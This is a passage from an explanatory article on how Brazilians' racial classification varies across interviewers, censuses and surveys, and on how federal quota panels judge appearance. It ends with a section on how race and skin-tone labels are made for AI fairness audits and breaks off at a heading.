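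That is hard to reconcile with the idea that successful Brazilians describe themselves as whiter than they look. It only weakly supports the idea that interviewers whiten them, since the share of people whom interviewers lightened doesn't rise steadily with education. The table is also limited because nobody can choose a category lighter than white, so anyone the interviewer called white can't appear in the "lighter" column. Educated Brazilians are more often white, which could explain part of the fall in that column.

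The number of mismatches also depends on how many methods of recording colour a researcher compares. Muniz (2012) compared several in *Preto no branco?*, using the same 2002 survey, and found that only half of the respondents would keep the same colour under all of them.

People may be seen as whiter because of their education rather than their money. Telles considered income, class position and education, and education was by far the best predictor of mismatches. The interviewers in 1995 classified people before asking about any of these, so they would have had to infer status from clues such as dress and speech, which are probably better signs of schooling than of wealth.

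Looking white could also raise a person's income. Suppose that two men both call themselves pardo, but one looks lighter. Employers may treat him as white and pay him more, and the interviewer may write "white" because of his appearance too. The survey would then show that pardos whom interviewers call white are better off, even if no interviewer had considered status. Telles and Lim lean towards whitening by status, and suggest that many of these people could pass for either category, so interviewers relied on status. Both explanations could be partly true. A survey would need to record skin colour separately to tell them apart.

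Evidence from 1995 and 2002 points to observers as the more likely source of whitening and suggests that the effect is smaller than the saying "money whitens" implies. Telles thinks the classic studies overstated it, and he found that education made almost no difference to how interviewers classified the darkest men.

### The interviewer's own colour

Most of the interviewers in 1995 were white and well educated, and the data do not record who interviewed whom. A health survey in Pelotas, a mostly white city in the far south, did record this. *Does the way I see you affect the way I see myself?* (Bastos, Dumith and colleagues, 2009) analysed nearly 3,000 interviews by 30 women, of whom 23 called themselves white, four preta and three parda. Each interviewer classified the person at the start of the visit and later asked "What is your color or race?", reading out the categories. The interviewers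 did not know what the researchers were testing.

The interviewer's colour made the clearest difference to the answers of men aged 40 or over:

| Men aged 40 or over | Called themselves white | Called themselves pardo | Called themselves preto |
|---|---|---|---|
| To white interviewers | 79.4% | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| To preta interviewers | 78.0% | 18.3% | 3.7% |

The share of whites hardly changed, but the division between pardo and preto did, and the effect disappeared when Bastos and colleagues merged those two categories. Women showed no statistically significant difference. Among the older men, the odds of answering pardo rather than white were 2.8 times as high with a preta interviewer (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.0), even after adjustment for income, schooling and marital status.

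In this survey, respondents' descriptions of their own colour varied more with the interviewer's colour than the interviewers' classifications of them did. Preta interviewers seemed less likely to class older men as preto, but the overall differences between interviewers' classifications were not statistically significant.

Bastos and colleagues call their findings preliminary, with good reason. Judging by the percentages, the preta interviewers met only about 109 men in this age group, of whom 20 answered pardo and four preto. There were only four of these interviewers, so the way one of them asked the question could account for much of the difference. The analysis allowed for similarities between people in the same neighbourhood, but not between people who had the same interviewer. The researchers also examined several subgroups and found the effect in one, which makes a chance result more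 likely. The study also does not explain why older men would avoid calling themselves preto to a preta interviewer.

A quality check in the same survey may be more useful for interpreting the 1995 figures. The team revisited a tenth of the respondents and repeated some of the questions, including the one on colour. Agreement between people's first and second answers had a kappa of 0.7, not far above the 0.63 between respondents and interviewers in 1995. The comparison is rough, since Pelotas has far fewer pardos than the country as a whole and kappa depends on the mix of categories. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between people and observers may come from people giving different answers about themselves on different days.

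## How have the boundaries of the category moved?

When people change the colour they report from one interview to the next, the category totals change only if more people switch in one direction than the other. If 1,000 people move from white to pardo and 800 move back, pardo gains 200 people without any births or immigration. Demographers call this reclassification. Between 1950 and 1980 it enlarged pardo, mostly with people who had previously reported preto. More recently, the net movement has been from white to pardo and from pardo to preto.

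### Colour terms in 1976

A handful of terms made up the great majority of answers to the open question about color in IBGE's 1976 survey. About a third of people called themselves moreno, few said pardo, and fewer than 1% said negro. The question is famous for its 136 different answers, which journalists like to list, as the Associated Press did in *136 variations of Brazilian skin colors*.

Moreno was popular partly because it covered so many people. In Datafolha's 1995 survey, 13.4% of those who chose white from the census list had first called themselves moreno, as had 60.5% of those who chose pardo and 38.3% of those who chose preto. A person who always identifies as moreno can therefore move between three census categories, depending on which one seems closest at the time.

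### Birth cohorts from 1950 to 1980

Carvalho, Wood and Andrade (2004), in *Estimating the stability of census-based racial/ethnic classifications*, compared whole groups across censuses, because a census does not record what each person answered in the previous one. The method takes the people recorded in one colour category in 1950, estimates how many should still be alive in 1980, and compares that number with how many people of the right age the 1980 census put in the same category. If 700 out of 1,000 pretos should have survived and the 1980 census counts only 434, then 38% of the expected pretos are missing, and unless they emigrated, they must have changed category.

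The real deficit for pretos was also 38%, while pardos exceeded their expected number by 34%. Carvalho and colleagues infer that a large proportion of the people who declared themselves preto in 1950 had switched to pardo by 1980.

This apparent lightening is only part of the movement, because whites were also about 7% short. Whites outnumbered pretos by more than five to one in 1950, so 7% of whites is roughly as many people as 38% of pretos. Pardo seems to have gained people from both groups, and perhaps half of its gain came from people whose answers had become darker.

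The estimates are net figures, so they miss anyone whose switch was offset by somebody else's. They also depend on assumptions about death rates, and they can't distinguish people changing how they identified from changes in how enumerators worked. In 1950, IBGE told enumerators not to use "morena" as an answer. Under the 1980 instructions, translated in IPUMS International's *Questionnaire Text*, enumerators were to mark parda for any answer other than white, black or yellow, with "dark" and "mulatto" given as examples. A woman who called herself morena in both years might have had to pick another word in 1950 and been recorded as parda in 1980. According to one history of the question, enumerators filled in colour without asking until 1960, although IBGE dates self-declaration to 1950.

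For 1980–90, Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern, possibly weaker.

### Moreno, pardo and negro from 1995 to 2008

Datafolha repeated its 1995 survey in 2008, again with an open question followed by the census list. The table excludes people who chose Indigenous or amarela from the list, leaving 4,582 people in 1995 and 2,595 in 2008.

| Answer | Own words, 1995 | Own words, 2008 | Census list, 1995 | Census list, 2008 |
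|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41.4% | 36.2% | 55.0% | 42.1% |
| Pardo | 6.4% | 19.5% | 31.8% | 41.3% |
| Preto | 4.6% | 4.7% | 13.2% | 16.6% |
| Moreno | 31.6% | 22.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Light moreno | 7.0% | 4.6% | not offered | not offered |
| Negro | 2.9% | 7.8% | not offered | not offered |

Between 1995 and 2008, the official term "pardo" was becoming an everyday word. Among people who chose it from a list, the share who had already used it unprompted rose from 18.4% to 45.5%.

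Use of "negro" also more than doubled, but the increase was almost entirely among people who chose preto from the list. The share of this group who called themselves negro rose from 18% to 40.4%, while the share among those who chose pardo stayed at around 2% to 3%. After adjustment for census category, education, income, age, sex and region, the odds of saying moreno were 60% lower in 2008 than in 1995, and the odds of saying negro were 75% higher.

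IBGE got similar results in 2008, when it asked its own open question in five states and the Federal District. Of the respondents, 21.7% said morena or a variant, 13.6% parda, 7.8% negra and 1.4% preta. In Amazonas, 49.2% used some form of morena.

The two Datafolha surveys interviewed different people, so they show how the population's answers changed but not which people changed theirs. Sampling may have exaggerated the change. The share choosing white from the list fell by 12.9 percentage points in 13 years, about twice as much as it fell in the census between 2000 and 2010. Datafolha also didn't record skin colour with a chart, so its figures can't show whether the pardos of 2008 looked like those of 1995.

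### The same skin colour, a different answer

Later surveys did record skin colour. In *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024) analysed 8,804 interviews from six rounds of the AmericasBarometer, a public opinion survey, between 2010 and 2023. Respondents chose their own racial category, and the interviewer matched each respondent's face to one of 11 skin tones on a card the respondent did not see. Freeman and colleagues called tones 1–3 light, 4–6 medium and 7–11 dark. They then used a statistical model to estimate how people in each group classified themselves over time, holding constant education, wealth, age, sex, region, urban residence and the interviewer's own skin colour.

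| Skin colour, by the interviewer's rating | Respondent's answer | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | White | 77% | 59% |
| Light | Pardo | 22% | 38% |
| Medium | White | 23% | under 7% |
| Medium | Preto or negro | 8% | 31% |
| Dark | Pardo | 42% | 25% |
| Dark | Preto or negro | 56% | 74% |

The boundaries of pardo moved on both sides, changing the category's membership far more than its size. People with medium skin who would once have answered white increasingly chose a darker category, while many people with medium or dark skin who would once have answered pardo now answered preto or negro. Across the whole sample, the white share fell from 39.2% to 32.4% and the preto or negro share rose from 10.6% to 20.5%, while the pardo share fell only from 50.1% to 47.0%.

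Interviewers rated 35.8% of people as light-skinned in 2010 and 43.2% in 2023, using the same colour card both times. Brazilians are unlikely to have become that much lighter in 13 years, so the interviewers' standards had probably changed. Some people rated light in 2023 may have been rated medium by the 2010 standards, which would put more pardos in the light group even if nobody had changed their answer.

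Freeman and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving every round the same mix of light, medium and dark skin as in 2023. They moved people between groups at random, favouring those close to a boundary. For example, two thirds of the people moved from medium to light had tone 4, the lightest medium tone. After this correction, the share of light-skinned people answering pardo rose from 30% to 35%, instead of from 22% to 38%. The results for medium and dark skin barely changed.

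The darkening at the middle and dark end of the scale is therefore well supported, while most of the apparent darkening among light-skinned people may come from drift in the ratings. The correction is a simulation that assumes the true mix of skin tones stayed constant, and nobody measured skin with an instrument. The drift suggests that a fixed colour card does not guarantee consistent ratings when people label images by skin tone.

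These surveys also differ from the census. They ask each respondent directly, whereas one resident can answer the census for a whole household. Their question does not include the words "colour or race", and their black category includes people who answer "negro".

### Changes within nine months

The surveys discussed so far compare different people at different dates. Muniz and Bailey (2022), in *Does race response shift impact racial inequality?*, followed the same people through IBGE's monthly employment survey in six metropolitan areas. They linked two interviews, nine months apart, for 400,046 people between 2002 and 2012. By the second interview, 16% had moved between white and the combined group of pretos and pardos, with 8.1% of the sample moving into the white category and 7.9% moving out of it.

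Part of this is probably noise. One person usually answered for the household, so if a husband answered in March and his wife in December, their son's recorded category could change even if he identified the same way both times.

In 2002, between 20% and 50% of pretos and pardos, depending on income, switched to white by the second interview. By 2012, the range had fallen to 10% to 30%. Switches from white to preto or pardo also became rarer, but by less. The non-white population can grow because fewer people enter the white category, even without an increase in the number leaving it.

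An earlier analysis of the same survey by Miranda, which Muniz and Bailey cite, kept pardo and preto separate and found that 23% of people changed category. Among pretos, 31% switched to pardo, while only 8% of pardos switched to preto. Preto could still grow from these switches because there are far more pardos. With the category shares of the 2022 census, 8% of pardos would be 3.6% of the population, and 31% of pretos would be 3.2%.

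*Estimating years lived across racial categories in Brazil*, by Muniz, Saperstein and Queiroz, uses data from the late 2010s to project nine-month changes in racial classification over a lifetime. It estimates that about half of Brazilians first classified as preto, and almost four in ten of those first classified as white, will be classified as pardo at some point. The average Brazilian would spend 40.5 years classified as pardo and about six as preto. These estimates describe how people are recorded in surveys better than how they identify. If some of the nine-month changes occurred because a different relative answered the survey, the projection repeats that noise over a lifetime.

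### The 2022 census

The census shows the combined result of reclassification, births, deaths and migration. The figures come from IBGE's *Identificação étnico-racial da população, por sexo e idade* (2023), and those for 2000 are from the census's long sample questionnaire.

| Category | 2000 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53.7% | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| Pardo | 38.5% | 43.1% | 45.3% |
| Preto | 6.2% | 7.6% | 10.2% |
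| Amarela | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Indigenous | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

In 2022, pardos outnumbered whites for the first time since the series began in 1991, mainly because the white share fell by 4.2 percentage points. The pardo share rose by 2.2 points, less than half its rise in the previous decade, while the preto share rose by 2.6 points. These changes are consistent with some people moving from white to pardo and others from pardo to preto. The pardo share has not grown in every period, and it fell between 1991 and 2000.

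According to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, the preto, pardo and Indigenous shares rose in every age group between 2010 and 2022. Births alone are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although each age group contained partly different people in the two years. Freeman and colleagues attribute most of the recent change to reclassification and cite an analysis that reached the same conclusion for 1990–2010.

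### How a confirmation question moved a boundary

The amarela row in the table shows the effect of wording alone. The 2016 field test showed that many Brazilians take "yellow" to mean a skin tone rather than an origin. This confusion dates back to at least 1980, when the census instructions warned enumerators not to classify people as amarela if their skin was yellow from malaria or hookworm.

Between 2000 and 2010, the number of people classed as amarela in Brazil's census rose by 176.4%. The increase was 12.1% in São Paulo, which has a large population of East Asian origin, and 1,648.6% in the north-eastern state of Paraíba, a pattern that immigration could not explain. In IBGE's 2008 survey, 72.5% of the people classed as amarela in São Paulo reported Asian origins, compared with 7.8% in Amazonas and nobody in Paraíba.

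For the 2022 census, IBGE added a confirmation step for people who answered amarela. The enumerator read out a message explaining that the category was for people of Japanese, Chinese or Korean origin and asked whether they confirmed the choice. If they said no, the enumerator asked the colour or race question again. The number of people in the category fell by 59.2%, from about 2.1 million to 850,130.

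Births, deaths and migration cannot plausibly explain a fall of more than a million people of East Asian origin in 12 years. IBGE's specialists also think that the confirmation question may have caused the fall. But IBGE had also restored a definition of parda that it dropped in 2010. In the 2016 field test, hearing that definition moved about half of the people first declared amarela out of the category, before the interviewer had defined amarela. Both changes were to the wording, so either way the boundary moved because people learned what the categories were supposed to mean.

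Some of the people missing from amarela answered parda instead. If two thirds of them did, roughly as in the field test, they would account for about half a percentage point of pardo's 2.2-point rise. Pardos would still have outnumbered whites without them.

### Campaigns, quotas, education or wording?

Differences in question wording explain the amarela figures well, but they can't explain the darkening that Freeman and colleagues found, because the AmericasBarometer asked the same question in every round.

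More schooling does not seem to be the main cause either. Brazilians with the same skin colour changed their answers by similar amounts at every level of education. Among people with medium or dark skin, those who had been to college moved towards preto somewhat faster than those with secondary schooling, but the difference was not statistically significant. But in 2008, pretos with some college education were about three times as likely to use the word negro as those with only elementary schooling.

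Quotas give people a reason to stop answering white. Some state universities introduced them in the early 2000s, and Congress extended them to all federal universities in 2012 and to the civil service in 2014. But quotas are open to both pardos and pretos, so they give people little reason to switch from pardo to preto, and much of the movement was between those two categories. The similar trends across education levels also weaken an explanation based on personal advantage, since the places mostly benefit people who have at least finished school. A weaker incentive could remain, because Freeman and colleagues mention a view that black people deserve the places more than mixed people do, which might lead some candidates to prefer preto.

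Exam records do not establish whether quotas led people to change their declared race. Senkevics, whom Muniz and Bailey cite, found that 22% of candidates who enrolled in the national high school exam, which universities use for admissions, changed their declared race between 2010 and 2014. Miranda found a similar rate, 23%, over only nine months in an employment survey, where changing an answer could not help anyone gain a place. To find an effect of quotas, a researcher would need to compare the direction of the changes among people who stood to benefit with that among people who did not.

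Freeman and colleagues suggest that the panels checking quota candidates may have discouraged light-skinned people from claiming to be pardo. This is consistent with the small change in that group after correcting for drift, but the change could also be small because most light-skinned people had never considered calling themselves anything but white. The surveys did not ask about the panels.

The campaigns of Brazil's black movement, which encouraged people to value being black, fit the shift towards preto better than quotas do. But none of these studies measured who had encountered the campaigns. A 2003 law also required schools to teach African and Afro-Brazilian history, and the public argument over quotas may have changed how people saw themselves, including those who would never apply for a place. All of this happened nationwide in the same years, so surveys that track national trends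 can't separate the effects.

The movement has had less success in persuading pardos to call themselves negro. Rocha and colleagues cite a recent Datafolha survey in which 60% of pardos said they did not consider themselves negro, although the 2010 statute counts all pardos as negro. The philosopher Sueli Carneiro sees those who reject the label as light-skinned black people who have trouble recognising themselves as black, because of shame or the national ideal of racial mixture. Rocha and colleagues reply that many pardos have Indigenous ancestry and no particular reason to call themselves negro. Each account probably describes some of the 60%, and a breakdown by region and ancestry would help to show how many.

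## How do Brazil's quota panels judge appearance?

A pardo who does not consider himself negro can still apply for a job reserved for negros, because the law goes by his answer to the census question. But he must also appear before a quota panel, which decides whether he looks preto or pardo. The census accepts any self-description, so someone can give a valid census answer and still be rejected by the panel.

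### Why Brazil has panels

Quotas based on self-declaration alone are easy to abuse, because a white candidate only has to tick a different box. Miguel (2026), in *Os desafios das comissões de heteroidentificação*, a column about studies of two university panels, reports that white people applied freely for reserved places where nobody checked. Dennis de Oliveira, who coordinates panels for hiring lecturers at a school of the University of São Paulo (USP), told Brasil de Fato that self-declaration would ideally be enough, but many white people had cheated. Neither estimates how common the fraud was.

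The Supreme Court upheld university quotas in 2012 and, in 2017, the 2014 law that reserved 20% of openings in the federal civil service for negros. *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH nº 1/2025* (MPF e DPU, 2025), a joint paper by federal prosecutors (MPF) and public defenders (DPU), quotes the 2017 ruling, which allowed other people to check a candidate's self-declaration if the check respects the candidate's dignity and the candidate can contest the result. The 2014 law was due to expire in June 2024, but the court kept it in force until a new law replaced it in June 2025.

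### The federal procedure of June 2025

*Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (Diário Oficial da União, 2025) splits the new law's 30% reserve into 25% of openings for pretos and pardos, 3% for Indigenous people and 2% for quilombolas. A joint instruction from three ministries, published in the same issue (Diário Oficial da União, 2025), sets the panels' working rules.

A candidate declares herself preta or parda when she registers and says whether she wants to compete for the reserved places as well as the unreserved ones. The organisers later call her before a panel, even if her marks would have earned her an unreserved place.

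The panel has five members, with five substitutes. They must live in Brazil, have an unblemished reputation and have taken a workshop or course on racial equality and racism. The organisers should prefer people with experience in the field, and must make the panel diverse in gender, colour and, where possible, region of origin. They publish the members' CVs but keep their names secret.

The session takes place in person unless the organisers give a reason for holding it by video. They film it, and a candidate who refuses to be filmed loses her claim to a reserved place. The candidate may not argue her case aloud. Each panel member judges her without talking to her or to the other members, and records a decision on an individual form.

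Panel members may consider only a candidate's phenotype as it appears at the session. The rules bar any proof based on ancestry and any medical, dermatological, genetic or anthropological report, so Marina, the imaginary woman from Belém, could not use her DNA percentages or a portrait of her black great-grandfather. Members must also ignore old photographs and any certificates from earlier panels that accepted her. Indigenous and quilombola candidates instead submit documents, such as a declaration signed by three members or leaders of their community, to prove that they belong to it, and nobody assesses their looks.

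Neither the decree nor the instruction lists which features count or describes what a pardo looks like. The instruction's only requirement on appearance is that candidates have physical traits that mark them as being of preta or parda colour, which is circular. According to the MPF and DPU, panels go by skin colour, hair texture and facial features. The five panel members decide how much weight to give each feature and where to draw the line between pardo and white.

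### How the votes combine

The panel decides by majority. A candidate it refuses can appeal to three new members, who watch the film and read the first panel's opinion and her written appeal. They also decide by majority, and she cannot appeal again within the competition. But if both panels refuse her and neither refusal was unanimous, her own declaration stands, because under the decree such split decisions count as reasonable doubt about her appearance.

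Suppose Marina applies for a federal job. Two members of the first panel see her as parda and three do not, so she loses. On appeal, one member accepts her and two refuse, so she loses again. Since at least one person on each panel accepted her, she keeps her claim to a reserved place, with only three of the eight votes. Other combinations produce less obvious results:

| First panel (for–against) | Appeal panel (for–against) | Result | Total votes for her |
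|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | not needed | accepted | 3 of 5 |
| 2–3 | 1–2 | accepted, because neither refusal was unanimous | 3 of 8 |
| 1–4 | 1–2 | accepted, because neither refusal was unanimous | 2 of 8 |
| 2–3 | 0–3 | refused | 2 of 8 |
| 0–5 | 2–1 | accepted by the appeal panel | 2 of 8 |
| 0–5 | 1–2 | refused | 1 of 8 |

Marina can win or lose with two of the eight votes, depending on which panel they came from. The rule about split votes can help her only if she appeals. If she accepts a 3–2 refusal, she loses the reserved place even though two of the five members agreed with her.

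A candidate whose quota claim is refused can still compete for the unreserved places if her marks are high enough. Otherwise she is eliminated. Refusal alone does not count as fraud, but if there are signs of bad faith, the organisers refer the case to the authorities, who can eliminate her or, if she has already started work, annul her appointment.

### Two universities, two voting rules

The decree covers federal hiring, and university admissions can work differently. USP's panels of five evaluators meet entirely online and decide by simple majority. At the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), near São Paulo, three evaluators meet the candidate in person, and one vote in favour is enough. Both universities assess skin colour, hair and facial features, and exclude family ancestry. Miguel takes the UFABC rules from a study of its panels in 2018–2022 and the USP rules from a study of 2023–2025.

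The voting rule can matter as much as the candidate's face. If organisers chose evaluators at random from a large trained pool, and 30% of the pool would see Marina as parda, she would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at UFABC, where at least one of three evaluators must say yes. A panel of five that decided by majority would accept her only 16% of the time.

Under the federal procedure, the first panel accepts her 16.3% of the time. It refuses her by a split vote 66.9% of the time, and she then needs at least one of the three votes on appeal, which she has a 65.7% chance of getting. It refuses her unanimously 16.8% of the time, and she then needs at least two of the three, which she has a 21.6% chance of getting. If she always appeals, her total chance of passing is 0.163 + (0.669 × 0.657) + (0.168 × 0.216) = 64%.

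| Share of evaluators who would accept the candidate | One vote in three is enough (UFABC) | Majority of five, before any appeal (USP) | Federal procedure, with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 93% |
| 30% | 66% | 16% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | 27% | 1% | 13% |

Real panel members share training and watch the same session, so their votes are probably more alike than random draws. Appeal members also know what the first panel decided. The exact percentages are therefore not reliable predictions, but the gap between the columns is large enough to show that two universities could refuse very different shares of light-skinned pardos even if their evaluators saw faces the same way.

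Rejected candidates filed 103 lawsuits against USP between 2023 and 2025. In a sample of 79 cases, the courts sided with the university in 80% of the 2023 decisions, but with the candidates in 55% of the 2024 decisions. Candidates won none of the five 2025 cases in the sample. The study that Miguel summarises attributes the 2024 result to a crisis of confidence, after news coverage of candidates for highly competitive courses and a debate about judging people by video. USP still judged people by video in 2025, so a change in that practice cannot explain the reversal that year. Five cases are too few to establish a trend. The rulings also don't show how often the panels were wrong, because they cover only people who sued, and a judge may rule on the fairness of the procedure without deciding what the candidate looks like.

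### Refusals in the national competition

In 2024 the federal government used a single national competition, the Concurso Nacional Unificado, to fill 6,640 posts. The ministry responsible told Brasil de Fato that 415,000 people had registered for the racial quotas and about 46,000 of them had reached the panel stage. The ministry used 637 panels with a total of 3,257 evaluators, an average of about 72 candidates per panel.

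Mello, Bianchi and Galvão report in *CPNU* that the share of quota candidates whose declarations passed verification ranged from 70% in Ceará and Sergipe to 94% in Amapá. The pass rate was between 76% and 87% in 22 of the 27 states (counting the Federal District).

These figures for the panels are only approximate. They seem to include every type of quota, and about a tenth of the people who registered for quotas registered as disabled or Indigenous candidates. They also combine pretos with pardos. If panels accepted nearly all pretos, the refusal rate for pardos would be higher than the combined rate, but the figures don't show by how much.

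Pass rates do not simply follow states' racial make-up. Santa Catarina and Rio Grande do Sul, in the mostly white far south, both had a rate of 82%. Sergipe's rate was 70%, while its neighbours Alagoas and Bahia had rates of 92% and 90%. Sergipe's panels may have been stricter, or its candidates may have looked different. The same uncertainty applies to interviewers in different cities in the 1995 survey.

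### Accepted by one panel and refused by another

Disagreement between panels is easier to interpret when they judge the same person. *Bancas de heteroidentificação e decisões que variam* (Resende, 2026) collects several such cases. In 2015, a panel for a public hospital company accepted a pharmacist as parda, but in 2024 a panel at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro refused her under the same quota law. The second panel wrote that she lacked the physical characteristics that mark people for social exclusion, a test that she says was not in the competition's rules. She appealed, then went to court and lost, and the reserved post stayed empty.

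Panels for the same hospital company and for a federal court had accepted another candidate, but in 2019 a panel for a different federal court, in Curitiba, rejected him after a session that he says lasted two minutes. He sued and lost. On appeal, two of the first three judges sided with him, but two more judges then joined the case and he lost by three to two. DOL's *Candidato tem cota racial negada no CE e aceita em Sergipe; entenda* (July 2026) reported that a 32-year-old man had failed before the labour court's panel in Ceará and passed before the one in Sergipe a few months later.

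In the best-known kind of contradiction, a panel reaches different decisions about two people who look alike. In 2007, identical twins took the University of Brasília's entrance exam, and the university's panel accepted one as negro and rejected the other.

Even competent panels should sometimes disagree. In the example where 30% of evaluators would accept Marina, she has a 64% chance of passing each federal competition. If she entered two, she would get opposite results 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time. A candidate whom 95% of evaluators would accept would almost never get opposite results. Contradictory decisions should therefore be concentrated among people near the boundary between pardo and white. Disagreement over whether someone is pardo or preto doesn't affect the decision, because both groups qualify for quotas.

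The individual cases do not show how often panels disagree, because they made the news for their conflicting results. Mello and colleagues counted outcomes, not agreement between panels. To measure agreement, a researcher would have to put the same candidates before two panels that did not know each other's decisions. Appeals are a poor substitute because they include only candidates the first panel refused, and the second panel reads the first one's opinion. Agreement within a panel would be easier to study, since the 2025 rules require each of the five members to fill in a separate form before the organisers combine the votes.

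*Ata da 118ª Reunião Extraordinária do CSAGU* (Advocacia-Geral da União, 2024), minutes from the federal attorney general's office, records a complaint from 34 candidates for government attorney posts that panels had refused too many pardos. The candidates argued that panel members should come from different places, because a person's home region affects whom they see as negro. Such an effect is plausible but, as with the 1995 interviewers, hard to separate from real differences in how people look from place to place. The 2025 decree requires regional variety on panels only where possible.

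### The dispute over unexplained refusals

The panels for the national competition met in November 2024. By January 2025, rejected candidates were complaining to prosecutors and public defenders. They said the only explanation they had received was "não enquadrado", roughly "does not qualify". They could not see the panel's opinion or the photographs from the session, and the online appeal form had too little space and did not accept attachments. The organisers had promised to publish the evaluators' names on 17 October but did so only the night before the sessions. The candidates also alleged that panels were systematically excluding negros whose skin was not very dark.

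The prosecutors recommended that the ministry hold back the final results, give reasons for each refusal and reopen appeals. The ministry declined, saying that trained panels had applied the legal criterion without bias and that its 2023 instruction did not require detailed reasons. It said short answers spared candidates embarrassment and kept the responses uniform. It confirmed that some candidates had failed after other panels had approved them, but said this was legitimate because each competition makes its own assessment. It also said the appeal form had enough space because the second panel had reviewed the images from the first session.

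In April, the MPF and DPU set out their objections in the joint paper. Brazilian administrative law requires public bodies to give clear, explicit reasons when they deny someone a right. A candidate who knows only that she "does not qualify" can't tell whether the panel based its decision on her hair, nose or skin, so she has little to argue against. The MPF and DPU attributed discrepancies between panels to the lack of common guidelines. They recommended standard forms with detailed reasons and visual scales for skin tone, hair texture and facial features. They also called for independent audits, especially where many candidates challenge the results.

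The ministry's point about consistency between competitions was reasonable, because if an earlier certificate were binding, one lenient panel could qualify somebody for life. Its defence of unexplained refusals is much weaker. A case before the CMRI (2025), a federal body that hears appeals over access to public information, illustrates this. A candidate who had declared himself pardo asked for the panels' reasons and for the images of himself. The ministry refused, calling them preparatory documents that had to stay restricted until the competition ended. He objected that they had already served their purpose, because both panels had rejected him. The federal comptroller's office sided with the ministry. The rules had given him two working days to appeal against the panel's decision, but he did not receive the papers until 9 April 2025, a month after the government had confirmed the competition's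 results.

The June 2025 instruction addressed only part of the criticism. Candidates now have a right to see the recording of their own session, on terms that each competition sets. But the model form for the panel's opinion still has just three boxes, for confirmation, majority refusal and unanimous refusal, followed by a standard sentence stating that the panel considered only phenotype. The form has no space for reasons and no scale for rating any feature. A government committee must review the procedure in June 2027, two years after the decree.

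The allegation that panels systematically exclude light-skinned negros remains unproven. Testing it would require separate refusal rates for pretos and pardos, and preferably a record of each candidate's skin tone. A high refusal rate among light-skinned candidates would not be enough to prove it, because the panels exist to turn away people who look white. Researchers would also need to know what race other Brazilians consider the refused candidates to be.

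The dispute continued in May 2026, when the foreign ministry removed Flávia Medeiros, an officer who had declared herself parda. She was back in her post after 24 days, according to *Oficial reintegrada ao Itamaraty diz que pardo também é negro* (Gouveia, 2026).

### Should appearance decide?

Oliveira's case for judging by looks relies on Nogueira's distinction between prejudice of mark (appearance) and prejudice of origin (ancestry). If Brazilians discriminate by visible marks, a quota meant for the targets of racism should go to people who have those marks. A man who looks white may never have experienced racism, even if his black grandmother suffered a great deal of it. Oliveira told Brasil de Fato that panels only decide who is eligible for a particular policy and do not certify anyone's racial identity, which is more complex than appearance. He prefers the term "heteroclassification"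 to "heteroidentification".

This is a good reason to exclude ancestry, but it does not show that panels can identify the people who face discrimination. Nogueira also thought the line between white and non-white was indefinite and shifted with the observer. Five trained strangers at a filmed session may draw it differently from an employer or a police officer. Defenders of panels can reply that there is no practical way to observe how others have treated a candidate throughout her life, and that five varied observers are better than one.

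The main argument against panels is that light-skinned negros lose places that the law meant for them. Hairstyle can also affect the decision. Miguel mentions women who straighten their hair and men who shave their heads, which can hide one of the features that panels look for. Under the 2025 rules, panels consider only a candidate's appearance at the session, so an old photograph of their natural hair can't help.

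A refused candidate may still compete for the unreserved places, but this is little help to someone whose marks are only high enough for a reserved one. The rule on split votes protects her better, as long as somebody on each panel sees her as parda. When a panel refuses someone under the 2025 rules, the place goes to the next preto or pardo candidate on the list, so accepting every doubtful case would take places from other quota candidates, including some with darker skin. That reason for refusing doubtful cases does not apply when nobody else is on the list, as may have happened with the post that the pharmacist lost in Rio.

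This argument fits pardos of mainly Indigenous ancestry less well. If Marina's looks come mostly from her Indigenous great-grandmother, a panel that expects African features may refuse her. Rocha and colleagues raised this danger about Amazonas. The Indigenous quota would not help, because she has no documents linking her to an Indigenous people. The federal criterion is traits of "preta or parda colour", with no mention of Africa, so a panel could accept her but does not have to. In the 2024 competition, 85% of quota candidates in Amazonas passed verification, a higher share than in most states. This does not suggest that refusals were unusually frequent there, though people who expected to be refused may never have applied.

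## How are race and skin-tone labels for AI audits made, and how consistent are they?

An annotator for an AI audit, unlike a Brazilian quota panel, often sees only one photograph. Dataset makers normally collect answers from three annotators per image, according to Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. They list four sources of labels: annotators, the people in the pictures, image captions and AI models. Captions rarely mention skin tone, so skin-tone tests depend on the other three.

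### Annotators who choose a race

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, labeled the faces in FairFace, the public collection that Khan and Stinson used to test emotion software. Its makers took the faces from Flickr photographs, showed each face to three workers and accepted a race if at least two chose it.

A majority vote can produce a clear label even when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of all workers would call a face Latino and 40% would call it White. Three workers picked at random would produce a Latino majority 65% of the time, and two separate rounds with three workers each would give the face different labels 46% of the time. A dataset that lists only the winning label does not distinguish this face from one on which everybody agrees.

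In some datasets, one person assigns the race labels. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, had a single annotator label faces in everyday photographs as Asian, Black, Indian or White, a list with no obvious place for a pardo person. The annotator could also mark a face as undetermined or, if it fitted none of the four categories, as "other". Moussi and colleagues dropped any photograph containing a face with either of these labels, which also removed the other faces in it.

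One person labelled all 16,256 images in the finished dataset, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. Moussi and colleagues used face recognition software to turn the clearest faces into lists of numbers, and found that faces with similar numbers mostly had the same label. This suggests that the annotator was consistent, but a second annotator could have been just as consistent and drawn the line between Indian and White somewhere else.

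### Annotators who match a skin tone

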